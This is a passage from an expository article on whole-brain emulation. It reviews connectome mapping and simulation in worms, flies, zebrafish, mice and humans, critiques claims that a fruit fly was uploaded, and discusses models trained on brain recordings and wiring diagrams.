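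No human emulation is close, so both readings probably give the same winner. The strict reading delays the penalties, and if it kept the question open until 2060, the question would resolve as ambiguous and nobody would get a score. Hanson and Fox's bet is even harder to settle, because a judge has to decide which machines count as human-level and then work out how much of the world's computing power they control.

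## The record of mapping and simulating whole brains

Emulation researchers have finished wiring maps for two of the five animals they study most, the roundworm and the fruit fly. They have also run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. No model yet behaves like its animal in more than a few situations. The table draws mainly on the reviews by Zanichelli and colleagues and by Schons.

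| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | A leading simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in several individuals | About half | 136 neurons with a virtual body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as one for eye movements |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
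| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | About 1 million | 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Small local samples | 86 billion neurons with estimated wiring |

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. By the same standard, nobody has recorded a whole brain in any species.

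### The worm

The 1986 map of the *C. elegans* nervous system took 15 years. The biologists' computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the job, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to the next. The tissue came from five worms, including a larva and a male, so the first connectome didn't describe any particular animal.

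The 1986 map had already achieved the complete scan that the roadmap set as a goal in 2008. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much this affects behaviour. If the effect is large, modellers can't safely combine one worm's wiring with another worm's recordings, as they have had to do so far.

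A wiring map also doesn't include the rules by which each cell responds. Most worm neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so the standard equations for spiking neurons don't fit them. Researchers could in principle learn the rules by watching the cells at work, but one of the largest datasets, from 2023, covers only about 150 neurons in each of some 60 worms, recorded for 16 minutes per worm at 1.7 images a second.

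In another 2023 experiment, Randi and colleagues tested directly whether wiring predicts the flow of signals. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on under light, activated neurons one at a time, and imaged the responses of the other neurons in the head, measuring 23,433 pairs in all. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, partly because neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and no worm simulation includes them.

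This is strong evidence that a connectome alone isn't enough to simulate the worm faithfully. It is weaker evidence about other animals because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, the worm relies unusually heavily on signals that bypass synapses.

In 2011, volunteers launched OpenWorm, the best-known attempt to simulate a worm. They lacked electrical measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so they used values from other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from neurons to muscles, so the worm can't sense anything.

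In 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence introduced BAAIWorm, a simulated worm whose neurons move its body and respond to what the body then senses. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrical recordings and grouped the remaining neurons by function. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real one does.

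The team tuned BAAIWorm's synapses to reproduce recorded activity, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The model includes only 45% of the worm's neurons and has one main behaviour, while a real worm can learn to associate a smell with food. BAAIWorm falls well short of the roadmap's species-generic emulation.

### The fruit fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Mineault (2026) estimates in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that proofreading the connectome's first version took 33 person-years.

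A model built on this map is the best evidence so far that wiring can predict function. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons and gave every one the same simple equations:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage drifts back towards a resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, while the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The change is positive if the neuron that fired is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, which software infers from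 the microscope images. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and resets.

The model by Shiu and colleagues has one free parameter, set to 0.275. Solving the model's equations shows that about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The researchers first tested their fly brain model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

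The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would do nothing, 4 also triggered it.

In the most convincing tests, the model predicted results that nobody knew beforehand. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to mildly salty food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed this. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, but the model predicted that only one group would strongly activate it. Imaging in live flies confirmed this prediction too.

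The model is less accurate where its simplifications matter. Its neurons never fire without input, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already active. In a real fly, an inhibitory cell type named Phantom triggers extension of the proboscis, probably by silencing another inhibitory cell, but the model doesn't reproduce this. It also fails to predict the role of a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues also left out gap junctions, neuron shapes, and internal states such as hunger, and they kept synapse strengths fixed, so the model can't learn.

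Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model, so the feeding tests provide little evidence about the rest of the brain. The model has no activity without input, so it doesn't meet the roadmap's standard for a functional emulation, which has to produce basic brain activity such as sleep or wakefulness. Nobody has tried the roadmap's insect test, which is to train an animal, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan retains what the animal learned.

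### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

The company's own technical account is much more cautious. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team joined Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds:

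1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns it into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the instruction for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Software controllers trained to imitate a fly's walk move the legs. A real fly has over 1,000 of the command neurons in step 3, but Eon used only a handful. The team manually set how strongly each one affects the body. They also fed in activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system, but they describe it as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

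*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon's model omits the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons coordinate a real fly's legs. A short script that groomed when dusty, fed on sugar and otherwise walked forward would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that controllers which keep a body walking steadily can hide errors in the brain model. It argues that researchers should compare both the model's neural activity and its behaviour with a real fly's.

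Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made the same point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton's team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked like a fly. Eon, by contrast, started with controllers that could already walk, so the walking in its simulation is even weaker evidence for its brain model.

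Eon could answer much of this by repeating its demonstration with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for the feeding circuit, but its technical account describes no such test. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded to The Transmitter that the fly isn't a full copy. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

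### The 91% and 95% accuracy figures

Andregg also cited "91% behavior accuracy". *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article from The Verge, found no explanation of the number in Eon's posts. The figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 study, in which 91% of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons respond to a taste or trigger a movement. None concerned the virtual fly's behaviour, because the 2024 model had no body.

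A figure of 95% circulated too. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, a repost of the announcement, gives it as the 2024 model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. The number fits the test on 106 neuron types, where the model was right about 10 that triggered the proboscis and 91 that didn't:

$$\frac{10 + 91}{106} \approx 95\%$$

But only 14 of the 106 types triggered it. Someone who predicted "no effect" every time would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. A fairer summary is that the model identified 10 of the 14 and gave one false positive, which is still very good for a model with one adjustable number. When Shiu and colleagues excluded this test, the model's overall accuracy fell from 91% to 84%.

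Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reported, citing Eon, that the virtual neurons' firing matched a real fly's with 95% accuracy. The 2024 study did not measure this, and it warned that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be right.

### A map that includes the nerve cord

Researchers had mapped part of what Eon's fly lacked before the video came out. The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, posted in October 2025, describes a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call this connectome the largest brain map to date.

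Modellers can now trace commands from the brain through the nerve cord towards the muscles, which probably matters a good deal for modelling behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, which covers another map of the fly's nervous system, reports that flies coordinate their behaviour through many local circuits.

After the September publication, hobbyists posted videos in which the male connectome seemed to play video games, including Beat Saber, where players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault checked the demonstrations whose code was public and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track and couldn't play others. Some projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could learn the task regardless of how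 the connectome was wired.

The new map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 29 minutes per neuron, close to the figure of about 26 minutes for the first version of FlyWire.

### Zebrafish and the limits of recording

Researchers have come closest to recording a whole brain in the larval zebrafish. The larva is transparent, and it breathes through its skin for about its first 15 days, so researchers can hold it in gel, awake and unparalysed, and film its neurons through a microscope.

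A collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to stimuli, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and over $10 million, and that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. With wiring and activity from the same fish, researchers can test how well one predicts the other. They have already used the recordings to compare networks that forecast brain activity.

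Existing methods of recording neurons trade off speed against coverage. Electrodes detect single spikes, but usually from only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, and inserting them damages tissue. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron is active, can record up to a million neurons in a mouse. However, the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes in many cells, and the microscope can't image deep into the brain. Researchers have used newer proteins that respond directly to voltage to record tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons at close to the speed of spikes, but only for short periods.

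Mapping doesn't face the same limits as recording, because a preserved brain stays still and a microscope can take years to image it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete maps of mammal brains long before complete recordings.

### Mouse and human brains

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain has, but people have proofread only a small fraction of them. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At that rate, proofreading the whole cubic millimetre would take about 2,700 person-years, some 60 times as long as proofreading the male fly took.

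The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. Neither sample comes near the roadmap's goal of a complete scan.

Simulations of the human brain have advanced much further than maps of it. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They ran the model for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which takes about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from other chips.

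The Fudan team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model can't contain the scanned person's memories or skills, because nobody measured the connections that store them. The Fudan run shows that present computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, if the neurons are simple. The much smaller fly model is a more informative step towards emulation, because its predictions about specific cells can be proved wrong.

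### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The two most famous brain simulation projects also began building simulations before anyone had mapped the wiring they needed. In 2015, six years after its founder, Henry Markram, promised a human brain within a decade, the Blue Brain Project published its main result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a small block of young rat cortex. Nobody had mapped that block, so a program placed the synapses using statistical rules drawn from tissue samples. The human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. Blue Brain ended in December 2024, after receiving roughly 20 million Swiss francs a year from the Swiss government for over a decade.

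The Human Brain Project started in 2013 with European Union backing. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) reports that the project promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, attracted $1 billion, drew an open letter of protest signed by 750 neuroscientists in 2014, and closed in 2023 without reaching its goal. The $1 billion was the planned budget, and actual spending was about €600 million. The signatories objected to the project's narrow aims and its management. After an outside review, the project gave simulation a smaller role. It left behind a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services for neuroscientists, and two large machines built from chips that imitate neurons.

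These failures are good evidence against ten-year promises. They are weaker evidence against the possibility of emulation, because neither project had a connectome to work from.

### The cost of a mouse connectome

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or around $5 million in total. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, mostly because software now does the first round of tracing. At that price, mapping a fly brain is affordable, but mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion.

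The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread a mouse brain works out at $100 to $300 a neuron. Schons puts the proofreading cost for rodents at about $1,000 a neuron, so Wellcome was already assuming a large improvement. Schons estimates the whole job at about $100 million in one place, and in another at the low hundreds of millions for a first mouse and tens of millions for later ones. These lower figures all depend on three techniques.

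**Automated tracing.** Tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons. Google's PATHFINDER includes a network trained on thousands of human-corrected neurons to recognize how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result looks and rejects bad joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's range to between $90 million and $260 million, but an estimate starting from $1,000 a neuron would still come to nearly $900 million.

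**Expansion microscopy.** Wellcome expected the electron microscopy alone to cost $200 million to $300 million, so even free proofreading wouldn't bring the total down to $100 million. Ordinary light microscopes are cheaper, but they can't separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart. Researchers get around this by filling the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies and adding water. The polymer swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly, so if it grows twentyfold in each direction, two points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. Staining the swollen tissue can also show which receptors and transmitters a synapse uses, which electron microscopy mostly doesn't show. So far researchers have achieved either the resolution needed to trace neurons or the speed needed to image a whole mouse brain, but not both.

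**Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, then stains the proteins in different colours. Twenty such proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of the same cell even with a gap between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept.

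A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Eon said in March 2026 that it would emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. That would require a complete map about five years before the public programme plans to be ready to make one.

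## Models trained on brain recordings and wiring diagrams

Even in a fly, nobody can measure cell by cell all the numbers that a wiring map leaves out. Many researchers now instead train a network by adjusting the unknown numbers until the network's activity matches recordings from a real brain. Companies train language models in much the same way, with text in place of brain activity.

A digital twin is a network trained on recordings from a brain to predict how that brain will respond to new input. Its internal connections needn't resemble the brain's. In a connectome-constrained model, researchers set the connections to match a measured wiring map and train only the remaining unknown parameters.

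### How the training works

Suppose researchers show a mouse a video and record $N$ neurons over $T$ time steps. They feed the same video to a network with parameters $\theta$, which outputs a prediction $\hat r_{n,t}$ for each neuron $n$ at each time $t$. A simple measure of the error, called the loss, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the recorded activity $r_{n,t}$:

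$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_{n,t}(\theta) - r_{n,t}\right)^2$$

Software then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

After many repetitions, the researchers test the network on recordings they left out of training, because it might have done well on the others by memorising them.

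The loss depends only on the outputs, so a network can reach a low loss through a mechanism quite unlike the brain's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a low loss establishes that the network is a simulation, but calling it an emulation requires further evidence.

### A digital twin of mouse vision

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice watched videos with their heads held still, but could walk on a treadmill. The network has four parts:

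- One part works out the mouse's view of the screen from the position of its eyes.
- Another estimates how alert and active the mouse is from its pupils and its walking.
- A large core turns the video into visual features, taking account of the mouse's state.
- A readout combines those features to predict each neuron's activity.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons, and then froze it. For each of four new mice, they fitted only the other three parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video.

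They used a loss based on the Poisson distribution, which suits counts such as spikes. For each neuron and time step, the loss is $\hat r - r\ln\hat r$, where $r$ is the recorded value and $\hat r$ is the prediction. If the recorded value is 2, the loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 2, 1 for a prediction of 1, and 1.23 for a prediction of 4. An error of a given size adds less to the loss when a neuron is busy than when it is quiet, which makes sense because busy neurons vary more. Using squared error instead gave results that were 9.6% worse.

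The new mice also saw five kinds of image not used in training: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise, and fields of moving dots. Each neuron's score was the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, divided by the correlation a perfect model could achieve given the neuron's noise. On new natural videos, models with the shared core passed a median score of 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of data from each mouse, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed over an hour. On the striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes, while the single-mouse networks needed more than an hour.

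The scores on unfamiliar images are good evidence that the core learned something general about how mice see. But the share of variation a model accounts for is the square of the correlation, so a score of 0.65 means it captures about 42% of what a perfect model could predict. The scoring also treats any difference in neural responses between repeated showings of the same video as noise. That is reasonable in a study of vision, but some of this variation may reflect what the mouse was remembering or about to do, which an emulation would also have to reproduce. Wang and colleagues note that the model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were passively watching.

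### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The mouse recordings covered a tiny fraction of each brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of forecasting activity across nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded. The six-day-old fish watched moving patterns for about two hours with its head fixed. Software read the swimming signals in its tail and moved the patterns to match, as if the fish were swimming through a real scene. A microscope recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons every 0.914 seconds.

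A competing model receives either the last 4 time steps of activity (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes), and has to forecast the next 32, or about half a minute. The score is the mean absolute error, calculated separately for each step $h$ into the future:

$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|\,N}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat A^{\,t}_{h,n} - A^{\,t}_{h,n}\right|$$

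Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of starting times, $A$ is the recorded activity and $\hat A$ is the forecast. The fish experienced nine visual conditions. Researchers can train models on 70% of the recording from eight of them, but the ninth is used only for testing.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared several networks with two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average as its prediction, and the other assumes that activity will repeat when a stimulus does. The networks generally beat the baselines but left plenty of room for improvement. A network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video did best overall.

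Three of the networks forecast each neuron's activity without using the activity of any other neuron. These models contain no interactions between neurons, so they can't reproduce the brain's causal dynamics, however accurate their forecasts are. A low error on ZAPBench is therefore weak evidence of emulation. The test should become more informative once the team finishes the connectome of the same fish.

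### Training a fly's wiring to do its job

Researchers have excellent wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain but much less complete recordings of its activity. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a network without any recordings. They reasoned that the fly's motion-detection circuits must perform that task well, so they gave the network the fly's wiring and trained it to detect motion.

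The model represents the first stages of vision behind the fly's right eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type have the same resting voltage and reaction speed, and that every synapse from one type to another has the same strength. This left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

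The researchers fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and adjusted the unknowns until a small second network could determine the motion in the clips from the model's activity. The second network received that activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

They could then use published recordings purely as a test. Many types of cell in a fly's visual system respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening, and experimenters had established the preference of 32 types. The median prediction across the trained models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified two well-known families of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5. They made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for a cell type called Tm4.

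Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the model predicted responses to brightening and darkening well but the direction of motion poorly. Models built only from a list of which cell types connect to which did poorly even after training.

This result is impressive for a model that was never fitted to neural activity, but the method requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. Motion detection in flies is unusually well understood, but nobody could specify the training task for most of the human cortex.

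### Why a good fit can still be wrong

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model because they suspected that the wiring and the task might not determine the unknown numbers. They were right. In a real fly, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 versions fell into three groups:

| What T4c prefers in the model | Average error on the motion task |
| --- | --- |
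| Upward motion, as in a real fly | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The versions that had the cell backwards performed less than 0.4% worse than those that had it right. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that one can't tell from the data which of several sets of parameters is the true one.

Even in a chain of three neurons, different connection strengths can produce the same recorded activity. Suppose A excites B with strength $a$, and B excites C with strength $b$, so that C's activity is $a \times b$ times A's. C is then six times as active as A whether $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ or $a = 6$ and $b = 1$. Someone who knows the wiring but records only A and C can't tell these cases apart, although B is three times as active in the second. If an experimenter stimulates B directly, C responds three times as strongly in the first case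 as in the second.

Recording B would settle the question. Similarly, when the researchers kept only the versions of the fly model in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the cell types that feed into T4c also had the right responses.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar study the problem more generally. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a brain, and trained a "student" with the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher. In its account of this work, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* notes that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the remaining ambiguity.

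The finding doesn't give one number of neurons for every brain, because the number needed presumably depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains. Neurons whose activity rises and falls together provide much the same information. Sparse wiring, which real brains have, also helps. When Lappalainen and colleagues used digit-recognising networks as artificial brains, models given only the wiring and the task matched the true activity with a median correlation of 0.85 if a tenth of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 if four-fifths did.

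If these results carry over to mammals, they would greatly help emulation, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal's brain. However, the student and the teacher followed the same equations, whereas a real brain differs from any current model in ways that no choice of parameters can correct. Simulated worms, for example, lack neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

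In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues fitted networks to recordings and tested how well the networks predicted the effects of using light to interfere with particular neurons. Some biological features, such as spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, can improve those predictions, both in simulated data and in mice. More realistic structure can therefore help networks predict what happens in situations that the recordings don't cover.

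### Larger models and human brains in 2026

In 2026 several teams began modeling the brain the way language models are built, by training large networks on as much data as they could collect. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or started building such models that year, and teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that more data will keep improving them. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes networks trained on what animals see and do and how their neurons respond. These networks have about a billion parameters, compared with 18 million for the video network in ZAPBench.

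In March, Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a digital twin of human responses to video, sound and language. The model passes a film or podcast through existing AI models and uses their output to predict activity across the cortex. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* explains that the model predicts blood oxygen, which rises and falls with nearby brain activity, and can't read anyone's mental state. The article describes the model as a large advance in scope rather than a single breakthrough. That seems a fair description of its contribution to emulation too, because it covers far more of the brain than the mouse model but in far less detail.

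Researchers have also begun to use wiring from mammals. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks whose starting connections reflect the wiring of nearly 12,000 mouse neurons did better on decision-making tasks than unconstrained networks. This suggests that mouse wiring is a useful starting point for training, but it doesn't show whether the networks predict what a mouse's neurons do.

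The most ambitious project on human brains, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, began on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding it, and Stanford won't disclose the amount.

The project will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields neurons produce, so it times activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned rounds, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements, and describe what they experienced, first with one scanner and then with the other.

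Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model fitted to both kinds of recording, and to behaviour, will reveal brain activity in more detail than either scanner can. The institute hopes this detail will rival that of recordings from inside the skull. The hypothesis is bold because a cubic millimetre of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and a huge number of different firing patterns would produce the same signal in both scanners (the identifiability problem). The project plans to check its models against new conditions, other groups' data and simpler models. Comparing the model's fine detail with recordings from electrodes in patients' brains would be the most convincing check.

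The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. The project was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants when *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) described it nine days after the launch. Its scientists mainly want a tool for research and medicine, for example to predict where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it behave like a healthy one.

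IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) uses "digital twin" in a much more demanding sense, to mean a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt as the original would, which is close to an emulation. A model that pools data from 100 people wouldn't be a digital twin in that sense.

### Lo-fi emulation

Some supporters of emulation hope that recordings like Stanford's could lead to a cheaper, "lo-fi" copy of a person. The person would spend many hours in scanners while talking, reading and solving problems. Researchers would then train a large network to reproduce both the brain recordings and the behaviour, without mapping the person's synapses. These supporters hope that a network that matches enough of both will also think much as the person does.

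The obvious difficulty is the amount of data. Stanford's plan works out at about 140 hours per person. Suppose that all of it came from MRI, with one reading a second from each of the brain's roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

$$1.2\times10^{6} \times 140 \times 3{,}600 \approx 6\times10^{11}\ \text{readings}$$

A human brain has about 1.7×10<sup>14</sup> synapses, or about 280 for every reading. Neighbouring readings also tend to rise and fall together, so the real shortfall in data is larger.

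Supporters can reply that the network needn't learn everything from one person. People's brains have much in common, so researchers could start from a language model or a model trained on data from many brains, and use the recordings only to learn how this person differs. The mouse results support this reply, since the shared core more than halved the data needed from each new mouse. The reply is good for abilities that work similarly in everyone, such as basic vision, but much weaker for memories, which are a large part of what makes people different.

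Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that noninvasive methods such as functional MRI don't provide the detail emulation requires, and implanted electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons.

Long-term memory and learning may be the hardest things to copy. If a person doesn't think of a particular childhood holiday during the recordings, the memory probably leaves no usable trace in the data. If asked about the holiday, a lo-fi copy would most likely invent an answer, like the language model trained on a diary. The copy would also need to form new memories as the person does, and a few hundred hours of recordings contain little information about how someone's habits and opinions change over years.

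### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to judge brain models on behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as on predicted activity. The table lists some possible tests, roughly in order of how close they come to testing for an emulation.

| Test | Best evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Predict responses to new input of a familiar kind | Mouse vision, by Wang and colleagues |
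| Predict responses to new kinds of input | The same model, on five kinds of image |
| Predict cells whose recordings played no part in training | Fly motion circuits, by Lappalainen and colleagues |
| Predict what happens when someone switches neurons on or off | The 2024 whole-brain fly model, for feeding and grooming; some success in mice by Sourmpis and colleagues |
| Learn something new as the original animal would | None |
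| Recall what one particular animal had learned | None |

A model with fixed parameters can pass the first four tests by correctly predicting the next few seconds or minutes. It could do very well on all four without containing any individual's memories. The last two tests matter most for the old forecasts, because the economic case for emulation was that one could copy a skilled worker without retraining the copy.

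### What this means for the order of arrival

Training on recordings makes emulation look more achievable than it would if researchers had to measure every parameter. If a wiring map and recordings from a small share of the neurons are enough, the shortage of data about how neurons behave will matter much less, and mapping will be the main obstacle. In Hanson's terms, scanning would then be more likely than cell modelling to come last, so emulation would arrive with more warning.

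Training models on brain recordings and wiring diagrams is unlikely to put emulation ahead of other AI. Both can use the same chips and training methods, and language models are already far ahead. A connectome-constrained model of a human brain would also require a human connectome, and nobody has yet completed one for a mouse.

A lo-fi copy could come sooner because it doesn't need a connectome. But if its developers took most of its knowledge from a language model and used brain recordings to add one person's habits and manner, it would be closer to de novo AI than to an emulation. It would reach human level mainly because the language model already had.

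## Why trained networks arrived before emulations

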